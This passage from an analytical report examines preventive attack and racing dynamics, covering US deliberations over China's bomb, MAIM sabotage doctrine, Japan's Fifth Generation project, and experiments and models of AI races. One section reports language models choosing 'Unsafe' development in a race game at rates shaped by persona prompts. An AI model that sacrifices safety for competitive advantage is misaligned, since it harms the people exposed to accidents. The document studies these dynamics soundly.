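The United States may have held back from a strike partly because officials came to see the loss from a Chinese bomb as small. A State Department study of October 1963 accepted that the bomb would help China to deter attacks on its own territory, but argued that the United States would remain so much stronger that it could respond to aggression in Asia much as before, without changing its policies. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) recounts that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study favourably. The title overstates the study's influence, since a strike would have had obvious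 dangers whatever the study concluded.

China's progress towards a bomb did not slow between January and October 1963. A forecaster who knew only that the president was alarmed would have overestimated the chance of an attack. The study's estimate of how much American power would shrink would have been a better guide. Japan's planners, by contrast, expected to lose more than half of their relative naval strength within three years.

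### Attack and sabotage in an AI race

Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this logic to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They work through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a study for RAND, an American research organisation. They conclude that preventive war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

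The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, does not rule out an attack by the state that is behind. In the conditions quoted by the newsletter Import AI, attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The likelihood also depends on whether an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Several of these conditions held for Japan in 1941, whose leaders expected a rapid and lasting decline and believed war was inevitable.

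In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make a much more alarming forecast. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival that comes close to building superintelligence alone. By superintelligence they mean AI that surpasses people in every field of strategic importance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, strike data centres or power plants. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are advocating attacks, and say that the threat could keep the peace by discouraging anyone from trying to build superintelligence alone.

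The two forecasts can both be right. If every government believes a rival would sabotage a bid for dominance, there may be no such bids, and so few attacks. The absence of attacks would then be weak evidence against MAIM. But we would also see no attacks if nobody had ever considered attacking, so a supporter of the theory needs other evidence, such as a government slowing a project after a threat.

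Critics of MAIM doubt that such threats would be safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that they could lead to military escalation, and questions how vulnerable a large, state-backed AI project would be to cyberattack. It also expects deterrence to slow AI progress rather than halt it for good. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that governments rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that stabilising measures can make the resulting threats less dangerous. Their first claim is too strong as a prediction, because the United States stayed passive while China built a bomb, although it never regarded China's advantage as insurmountable.

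Policy analysts have since openly discussed what the United States might do if China gets ahead. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers how AGI would affect competition between the two countries, without predicting whether or when it will arrive. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the CNAS paper's lead author, Jacob Stokes, who discusses sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and calls an attack with missiles and bombs the most dangerous option. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied in *Military strikes on China's data centers?* that both countries are nuclear powers and that China would not let such a plan succeed. These publications are not government decisions, so they are better evidence that analysts consider an attack possible than that one is likely.

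### Telling who is ahead

Japan's leaders could count barrels of oil and read about American shipbuilding in the newspapers. A government in an AI race would know much less. It can compare the test scores of published models, but a rival may have a stronger model that it has not released. Test scores are also a poor guide to how much military power a model would add, which the government would want to know before starting a war.

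In the numerical example, the state was certain that it was declining. If it kept its present strength instead, the settlement would be worth the full 40, because the rival would have no opportunity to break it. A state unsure which will happen should attack only if it is more than about 71% sure that it is declining. Doubt therefore favours waiting for a leader who reasons this way, but a frightened leader might assume the worst after a false report of a breakthrough. A real breakthrough could also stay secret until it was too late to attack.

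The expected length of the decline matters just as much. A government that thinks it can copy a rival's model within a year has little reason to go to war over the delay. If it believes that the first advanced system will speed up the research that produces the next one, it may think it will never catch up. Nobody can determine by counting whether a state could catch up, so leaders will depend on advisers, as Kennedy's officials did. Import AI points out that informing governments about how powerful AGI could be might also give them a reason to attack.

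A country could reduce the danger by making itself harder to overpower. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States work on resilience and countering military uses of AI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. If that worked, coming second would do the United States less harm, so it would have less reason to attack. The proposal would not reassure China unless China could protect itself in the same way.

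### Whether an attack would work

The attack on Pearl Harbor did less lasting damage than it might have. It hit eight battleships, but the US Navy repaired six of them and returned them to service. The American aircraft carriers were at sea, and the oil tanks and repair shops survived. Yamamoto wanted only about six months to conquer Southeast Asia, and the attack gave him most of that. But it also united Americans behind a war that destroyed Japan's empire.

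An attack on data centres would also probably delay the rival rather than defeat it. The rival could keep copies of its models elsewhere, and its engineers would still know how to build them. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 shows that missiles can reach such buildings. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and ordering a strike during a conflict is a much easier decision than starting a war with a nuclear power.

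A state would lose less from sabotage than from war. Suppose the risk of nuclear retaliation raises the expected losses from war in the example from 10 to 25, so that war is worth only 5. Sabotage brings a loss of 5 and has a 30% chance of preventing the decline, which would make the settlement worth 40 again instead of 12. Sabotage is then worth 15.4 (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 12 − 5), more than war (5) or waiting (12). It would no longer be better than waiting if it were likely to provoke a war, or if the rival's security reduced the chance of success below about 18%.

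States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and, more recently, cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's programme and by the United States on North Korea's. Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. These cases make sabotage between the United States and China more plausible than open attack, but they don't support a precise probability. A forecaster may not learn whether a prediction of sabotage was right, because the saboteur has good reason to keep it secret and the victim may mistake the damage for an ordinary fault.

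## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American response

One international rivalry over AI has already ended. In the early 1980s, many people in the United States and Britain came to believe that Japan was about to take the lead in AI, and both governments spent heavily in response. Japan published its plans for the Fifth Generation project and welcomed visitors, so outsiders could judge it far more easily than a secret project. Several people who looked closely thought Japan was behind, but the American and British spending continued.

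### What Japan announced

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had helped build the country's steel, consumer electronics and memory-chip industries. In October 1981, after about three years of study, it presented plans for a new kind of computer at a conference in Tokyo. Engineers distinguished the first four generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors. MITI's "fifth generation" would differ in its purpose, which was to reason from stored knowledge.

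The designers chose a method called logic programming. A programmer gives the computer facts, such as who is whose father, and rules, such as that a father's father is a grandfather. The computer answers questions by proving statements from these facts and rules, and each step in a proof is a logical inference. A typical machine of the time made about 100,000 inferences a second. The project aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion by having many processors work on a problem at once.

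In 1982 MITI and Japan's leading computer companies set up an institute, ICOT, to run the project for about ten years, with engineers on loan from the companies. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. IBM spent about $1.5 billion on research in 1982, roughly 40 times the project's average annual cost.

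MITI also wanted prestige. In recollections published on the website of AIST, a Japanese research institute, an evaluator said the project was meant to refute the charge that Japan only exploited foreign knowledge. The plan was therefore to share the results with other countries, which is unusual in a technology race.

### The alarm abroad

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, who led a pioneering group in expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. Their 1983 book argued that such programs would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States was in deep trouble unless it organised an effort to compete. Their magazine text of the same title, *The fifth generation* (1984), opens with the ancient Chinese strategist Sun Tzu on knowledge as power in war.

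John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was much less alarmed. In a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he noted that ICOT had only about 40 engineers. He thought they would succeed in building parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. He doubted that they would achieve common-sense reasoning in ten years, because it required discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, he found nobody working on that problem. He also noticed that Western computer scientists were using the project to spur their own governments to act.

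The warning was plausible because Japan had recently beaten American companies in other industries. It had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and had taken the lead in making cars. Engineers already knew how to make both products, and Japanese companies had learned to make them better. Nobody knew how to make a machine with common sense, so Japan's success with chips and cars was weak evidence of how it would do in AI.

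### The Strategic Computing Initiative

The main American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, had been rebuilding his budget since 1979. In late 1981 he suggested a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, just as Japan was presenting its plans. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, treats the timing as a coincidence.

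In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years. He justified the sum by citing competition with Japan and called AI the last bastion of American leadership in computing. By May 1983 he was presenting the Soviet Union, rather than Japan, as the main threat.

The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with the needs of the armed forces, and its summary and introduction do not mention Japan. A chapter on military needs describes a radar that lost track of four aircraft when they suddenly split up, a tactic its designers had not foreseen. DARPA proposed a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. It estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million.

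Cooper reserved the argument about a Japanese threat for Congress. According to Roland and Shiman, he and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that the country was far behind in AI and had taken the wrong approach. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." Congress needed little persuading. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. He recommended spending much more than the $50 million DARPA wanted for the first year. President Ronald Reagan signed the appropriation in December 1983.

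A forecaster who had privately asked Cooper how far ahead Japan was would have received an accurate answer, but might have wrongly concluded that the United States would not respond. Japan's project probably made the programme larger or made Congress approve it sooner, but it did not create the demand for it, since Kahn already wanted the money and Reagan was already increasing military spending.

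Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of fears of nuclear war, objected to weapons that could kill without a human decision and argued that AI was too unreliable to control them. Their opposition did not slow the programme, and Roland and Shiman think it even improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon. Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel also doubted that AI was ready for the planned uses, but the panel did not report until December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money.

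### Joint research and antitrust law

American companies were organising their own response. In early 1982 William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, gathered 18 industry leaders in Orlando. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), in which competing companies would share the cost and results of research. It opened in September 1983 with 19 members, who invested about $300 million over the next eight years. Many Americans attributed Japan's success to this kind of cooperation, organised by MITI, and MCC's founders wanted the same benefits without government control.

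Cooper and Kahn toured the industry at about the same time and thought it was indifferent to new research. Roland and Shiman suggest that companies were mainly reluctant to work with the government and afraid of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Justice Department had sued IBM in 1969 and AT&T in 1974, and both companies declined to join MCC.

In 1984 Congress cut by two-thirds the antitrust damages that joint research ventures could face, and by 1991 more than 173 ventures had registered. Companies had feared antitrust cases long before 1981, but the rivalry with Japan gave Congress a reason to relax the law. Unlike the extra spending, the change risked weakening competition, because companies that meet to discuss research can also agree to compete less.

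### Britain's Alvey programme

Japan invited Britain to take part in its project, and a British delegation attended the Tokyo conference. The government then responded to the Japanese programme by forming a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom, which reported in October 1982 (Alvey, *UK response to the 'fifth generation'*, 1983). The committee proposed spending £350 million over five years. In February 1983 the minister Kenneth Baker told the House of Commons that the government was still considering the proposal (Hansard, 1983). The programme began later that year. The government paid £200 million and industry paid the rest (Elektor, *Computers of tomorrow*, 1986).

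Margaret Thatcher's government generally opposed subsidies to industry. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asked why it had nonetheless put public money into one of Britain's fastest-growing industries. Rivalry with Japan partly explains the decision, because it let ministers present the subsidy as a response to a foreign challenge. In January 1984, a speaker in the House of Lords said that Japan's programme had marked a new epoch (Hansard, 1984).

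Britain also had problems that predated the Tokyo conference. Its largest computer maker, ICL, was struggling to survive and negotiating with Japan's Fujitsu. Its AI researchers had been short of money since 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damaging report on their field. The Alvey programme funded chips, software engineering and better ways for people to use computers, as well as knowledge-based systems. As of 2018, Britain had not run a larger programme of its kind, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018).

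The American and British programmes together cost several times as much as the Japanese project that prompted them. DARPA alone spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. According to an American paper from the 1980s, which the Nautilus Institute (2012) later published, the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to computer research.

### What Japan built

ICOT completed its prototype in 1992. The project produced five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. In its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, ICOT claimed that its machines were the most powerful in the world for processing symbols and that they ran some programs dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor. The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the gains from parallel processing in his *Evaluation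 Report on the FGCS Project* (1992).

The machines failed commercially because ordinary computers had improved so quickly. If a processor's speed doubles every 18 months, it becomes a hundred times faster in ten years, so customers had little reason to buy a machine that needed special hardware and a special programming language. The project had trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers, according to a 1992 New York Times article summarised by Watkins, but it had not produced a machine with common sense. McCarthy's forecast was right about both the engineering and the science.

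Ordinary computers also destroyed the American market for specialised AI machines. Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc. sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. By 1987 cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could run Lisp well enough. Lisp Machine Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics followed in 1993. Both had lost their customers to American workstation makers while the US government was focused on competition from Japan.

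### The cuts to Strategic Computing

DARPA's programme was already receiving less than planned by 1985, as figures from Roland and Shiman show.

| Fiscal year | Planned ($ million) | Spent or available ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | 150 | 132 |

The early cuts had causes other than broken promises. In 1984 the Pentagon moved research on gallium arsenide, a chip material that withstands radiation, to Reagan's missile defence programme. Transfers like this explain most of the shortfall in 1985. In 1986 a new law to reduce the federal deficit forced cuts across the government, and because Reagan exempted missile defence, other military research lost more. DARPA's new leaders also preferred other projects, including an aircraft meant to fly into orbit.

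Disappointment with AI probably did not cause these cuts, because AI research was not cut the most. Its budget fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million in 1986, then rose to $22.9 million in 1987, while the budget for parallel computers fell by almost half over the same period. Some people in the programme thought the cuts caused its failures, rather than the reverse. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, bought one self-driving vehicle instead of five.

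Disappointing results had more influence on later decisions. The army never took much interest in DARPA's main self-driving vehicle, which became an expensive embarrassment, although the navy found DARPA's planning software useful. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987, doubted that AI would soon make much progress and cut its funding sharply. DARPA kept the parallel computing work and renamed the effort "high performance computing". The British government reduced Alvey's funding from 1988, according to the encyclopedia entry *Alvey Programme*.

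A forecaster in 1983 could have predicted that spending would rise and that some disappointment would follow, because McCarthy had already explained why the most ambitious goals could not be scheduled. The timing of the first cuts was harder to predict because it depended on the federal deficit and on who ran DARPA.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

DARPA began as a response to an earlier scare, the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had created DARPA (then called ARPA) and NASA, and had passed a law to fund more science education. The Soviet Union was ahead in lifting heavy loads, but in September 1956 an American army team had flown a rocket that could probably have launched a small satellite with minor changes. Sputnik suddenly made Americans think much less of their own rockets, although the launch had not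 made Soviet rockets any better.

Many Americans then came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, privately told reporters that there was no gap, yet in March Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles. In September American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had. Correcting the estimate did not reverse the policy, partly because the armed forces and their suppliers wanted the missiles anyway.

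### Estimating the real gap and the perceived one

These cases suggest that a forecaster needs separate estimates of how far ahead a rival is and how far ahead a government will think it is. Budgets, staff numbers and visits by specialists were good guides to the real gap in the 1980s. Congressional hearings and the memory of losing other industries to the same rival were better guides to the perceived gap. Officials' public statements are hard to interpret because officials, like Cooper, may exaggerate a gap to get money. If a perceived gap leads to action, the proposals that officials and companies already have are likely to shape the response.

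Sputnik, the missile gap and the Fifth Generation are famous because governments responded to them, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments ignore a rival. Governments sometimes ignore a rival that is really ahead. In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, although the Soviet Union and an Anglo-French partnership were already flying theirs. Supporters had warned of lost sales and prestige, but critics persuaded Congress that the aircraft would be too expensive, noisy and polluting.

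## Experiments and models of an AI race

Congress decided only once how to respond to Japan's plans, so nobody can find out what it would have done if those plans had attracted less attention. Researchers can instead have hundreds of people play an invented race and record every move. Others describe a race in equations and work out what a company would do if it cared only about its own gain. Both methods leave out most of what makes a real company hard to predict. This makes it easier to see why the actors behave as they do, but harder to know whether a company with a board, a payroll and investors would behave the same way.

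### A race between two invented companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited paid participants online and paired them to play companies racing for technological supremacy. About 340 people finished the game. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned more per round, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe.

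The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. The company with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied shared it. But a winner that had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

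The table shows four races that end after five rounds, with a maximum risk of 60%. The average results take into account the chance of a setback.

| Moves | Steps (A, B) | Winner's chance of a setback | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 5, 5 | None | 55 | 55 |
| A Unsafe in round 1, otherwise both Safe | 5.5, 5 | 12% | 93.6 | 4.6 |
| The same, but B Unsafe in rounds 2 and 3 | 5.5, 6 | 24% | 5.6 | 81.6 |
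| Both always Unsafe | 7.5, 7.5 | 60% each | 24 | 24 |

If company A makes a single Unsafe move, it wins the race and leaves company B with almost nothing. B can then recover by making two Unsafe moves. If the companies keep responding to each other this way, both end up with less than half of what they would have earned by staying Safe.

In the game, only a winner can suffer a setback. A player who expects to lose therefore risks nothing by choosing Unsafe, which earns more in every round, and is in a similar position to the owners of an insolvent savings bank. In a real race, an accident could also hurt the company in second place.

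Under the same rule, a player can do better by losing on purpose. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and A always chooses Unsafe. If B does the same, it averages 6 units over five rounds. If B chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on, it finishes half a step behind, avoids any setback and keeps 8.6 units.

When the maximum risk is 10%, it is too small to outweigh the higher earnings from choosing Unsafe. Over a race of average length (nine rounds), two companies that always choose Unsafe earn 61.2 units each, and two that always choose Safe earn 59. At every risk level, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk, so the game leaves out the customers and bystanders whom an AI accident might harm.

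### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, filing them publicly before collecting the data. They predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups.

They also predicted that players' appetite for risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but not in which direction. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices did not predict play in the race. The gambles offered only gains, so they could not measure whether a player seeks risk when facing losses. Still, the result is a reason for caution about forecasting a company's behaviour from its chief executive's reputation for boldness.

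After these results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups, although one caption in the paper reverses the comparison. But about 69% of the new players were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a maximum risk of 60%, and they played months later. When the analysis controlled for nationality and several other differences, the effect of the risk level was no longer significant.

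Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The model predicts that when pressure to copy success is strong, Unsafe play will be nearly universal at the two lower risk levels and almost vanish at the 90% risk level. People showed no such change, and the model came close to their behaviour only when its players responded much less to payoffs and experimented more.

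### The rival's last move and the player's position

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for what explained the choices, using 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. They turned to these analyses because their predictions had failed, so the results are exploratory and better treated as ideas to test in the next experiment than as confirmed findings.

The rival's last move was the clearest predictor of a player's next move. Its coefficient in the fullest version of the regression was 0.607, so for a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move, the chance after an Unsafe move would be about 65%.

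Position had a smaller effect, which depended on what had just happened. The table sums coefficients from the same regression to show how each step of lead changes the odds of choosing Unsafe.

| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Odds of Unsafe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | 0.92 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | 1.19 |
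| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 1.23 |

After two Safe moves, players who were ahead became more careful and players who were behind took more risk. Falling one step behind would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. The effect reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, which raises the effect's coefficient by 0.466 in the regression. Players chose Unsafe in 58% of all decisions, so the situation that best fits the paper's title, two Safe moves, was not the usual one.

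The −0.296 coefficient is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048). When Fernández Domingos and Han left each player's first move out of the regression, it shrank to −0.238 and was no longer significant. Simpler regressions, which assume that position has the same effect in every situation, gave small positive coefficients, which suggest, if anything, that players who were ahead took more risk. In their preregistered regression, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout, both position (p = 0.064) and the rival's last move (p = 0.057) narrowly missed significance.

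A player's position is also hard to interpret because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) analysed the same human data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Leaders will therefore include many people who tend to choose Unsafe whatever their position, which could hide any tendency to take risks when behind. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against interpreting the coefficients as causal effects.

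The experiment therefore doesn't adequately support the claim in the paper's title. It gives fairly good evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but only weak, conditional evidence that falling behind makes them take risks. Because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play resulted from competition. An experimenter could test the title's claim directly by giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start.

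Even together, these factors predict individual choices poorly. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict people's next moves from the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between the two players, the maximum risk and the round number. Its balanced accuracy, which counts Safe and Unsafe moves equally, was 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A forecaster would usually have less information about a real company's situation than the program was given about the players'.

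### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues also had language models play the game. Fernández Domingos and Han co-authored this study, and it used the same human data as the original, so it was not an independent check. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

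OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, was one of the worst predictors of the model's. Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to its rival, as people did, while two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

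People's play also varied more than any model's. Pham and colleagues grouped the races into 11 common patterns of play. Human players showed all 11, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. A forecaster who ran one model a thousand times might therefore see a narrow range of results and mistake it for certainty. The same problem could arise when researchers use language models in place of political leaders in war games.

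The models were also very sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive at six levels of willingness to take risks, and moving from the lowest to the highest raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. People's measured appetite for risk had made almost no difference. A simulated executive's choices may therefore mostly reflect the character the forecaster wrote for it.

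In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% in the lead, which is consistent with the title of the human study. When its instructions made it more tolerant of risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead than in last place. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because choosing Unsafe had put it in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's behavior varied little with position.

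The models may not have kept track of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven they compared with people. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but Pham and colleagues don't report the same test for them.

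### Cutting corners and giving up

Formal models describe what an actor would do if it understood the game perfectly. Much of the work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. It showed how the value of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety, even though a disaster would hurt them too.

Suppose two equally able companies compete for a prize of 100. A careful company builds a safe system. A careless one has an 80% chance of beating a careful rival, but if it wins, its system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both companies with nothing. Two careful companies can each expect 50. If one becomes careless, it can expect 64 (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and its rival only 20. If both are careless, they can expect 40 each. Each company does better by being careless whatever its rival does, so both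 end up worse off than if both had been careful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, point out that developers in the 2016 model make their decisions once and for all. The model therefore can't show how a developer would react to a rival's gain partway through the race. Economists had already studied such reactions in patent races, where the first company to finish an invention takes the whole reward. In 1985 and 1987, Christopher Harris and John Vickers published models in which companies can watch each other's progress, and found that the one behind may become discouraged.

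Research costs money, so a company that falls far behind in a race may do better to stop. Suppose that staying in the race costs 10 and the prize is 100. A company with an even chance of winning can expect to gain 40 by staying in, but one with a 5% chance can expect to lose 5. A leader whose rival has given up has less reason to hurry. On this account, a widening gap could make both companies more cautious, and competition would be most intense when they are nearly level.

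The experiment could not show whether some AI developers would give up when they fall far behind. Players paid nothing to stay in the race, and the faster option earned more in every round, so even a player who was hopelessly behind had no reason to slow down.

### When rivals would slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only when the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge.

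The result depends on how the risk compares with the profits from speed. Suppose that racing for a year raises a company's own profits by 40% and reduces its rival's by 30%, that the two effects add up, and that safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both companies race, their profits grow by about 10% a year, compared with about 5% and no danger if both slow to the pace of safety knowledge. A company that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up about 20 percentage points of profit growth a year.

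If racing carries a constant risk of disaster, what the companies do depends on the size of that risk. Below 5% a year, they race. Above 20%, a company does better to slow down even if its rival never does, so the race cannot last. Between 5% and 20%, both racing and restraint can last, because each company races if it expects the other to race, and can hold back if it expects the other to hold back. In that range, a forecaster who knew the companies' profits and the risk exactly could still be unable to predict what they would do.

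In the version where the companies slow down, the laggard still races until it catches up, while the leader may pause to wait for it. The laggard's speed adds no risk until it takes the lead, because the danger depends only on the most advanced system. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait, because waiting would sacrifice too much and would not remove the danger soon enough.

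Secrecy makes slowing down harder to sustain. If a company can hide a new model for some time, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the range where both outcomes are possible, Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint can survive only short delays of this kind, as long as the danger doesn't grow too large when the companies get far ahead. In another paper from 2026, Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which stopping is permanent, and focus on how quickly rivals can monitor each other and how rational each believes the other to be.

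In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger grows as companies get further ahead of safety knowledge, impatience makes racing more likely, because an impatient company gives less weight to dangers years ahead. A company with only six months of cash has an obvious reason to be impatient. But the model applies only loosely to such a company, because it assumes that patience is fixed and development is free, so companies never run out of money.

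### Three laboratories and 18 months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. The model covers the time between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide what share of their computing power to use for making their models more capable. In the model, racing laboratories use 50% and take 18 months. If a common rule set the share for all three to maximise their joint gain, they would use 0.06% and take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

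The model produces the 69 months, but the 18 months is an input. Gan took that figure and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an organisation that forecasts AI development, and assumed that racing laboratories spend 50%. He then calculated how much the commercial prize must reward early arrival for laboratories to choose the 18-month pace.

With the reward Gan fitted, arriving a month earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize, which raises its expected payoff by 2.5%. Getting the money sooner adds 0.25%, for a total of 2.75%. Gan measures the danger as an accumulated hazard, on a scale where 139% corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the hazard, so it accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the hazard by at least 8.3 points (3 × 2.75).

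Under a common rule, no laboratory gains a place by hurrying, and all three reduce the hazard together. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by just 0.25 points, which is why the common rule is so much slower. But the 2.5% is the amount needed to explain the speed Gan assumed, not a figure he observed in any market, so the model is not evidence that laboratories race because of the prize.

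The conclusions also depend heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe in a race. If it is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule allows more research, and Gan's formula gives a period of about 48 months rather than 69. Below about 12%, no reward for arriving first could make the laboratories choose the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those surveys did not cover a race of this kind.

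The share of the danger that Gan attributes to rivalry also depends on the chance of catastrophe and the order in which the causes are removed. With a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule, but removing it closes only 39% if each laboratory already takes full account of the hazard from its own research. Neither order is more correct, so Gan also gives the average, 65%. For the lower chance of catastrophe, the average is 44%.

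In Gan's model, the laboratories' payoff depends on what they will be worth at the end and doesn't include revenue from customers. Their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. A laboratory can't miss a sales target, lose its investors or cancel a data centre, so the results are about rivalry and don't show how a laboratory would respond to losses or stagnation.

The model does not represent business failure directly, but it does vary the number of laboratories. Two racing laboratories would devote 11% of their computing power to research, take about 28 months and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months. If one of three laboratories went bankrupt, the survivors would therefore slow down. This forecast assumes neither survivor buys the failed laboratory's chips or hires its engineers, though both would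 surely try.

### The White House Accord in Gan's model

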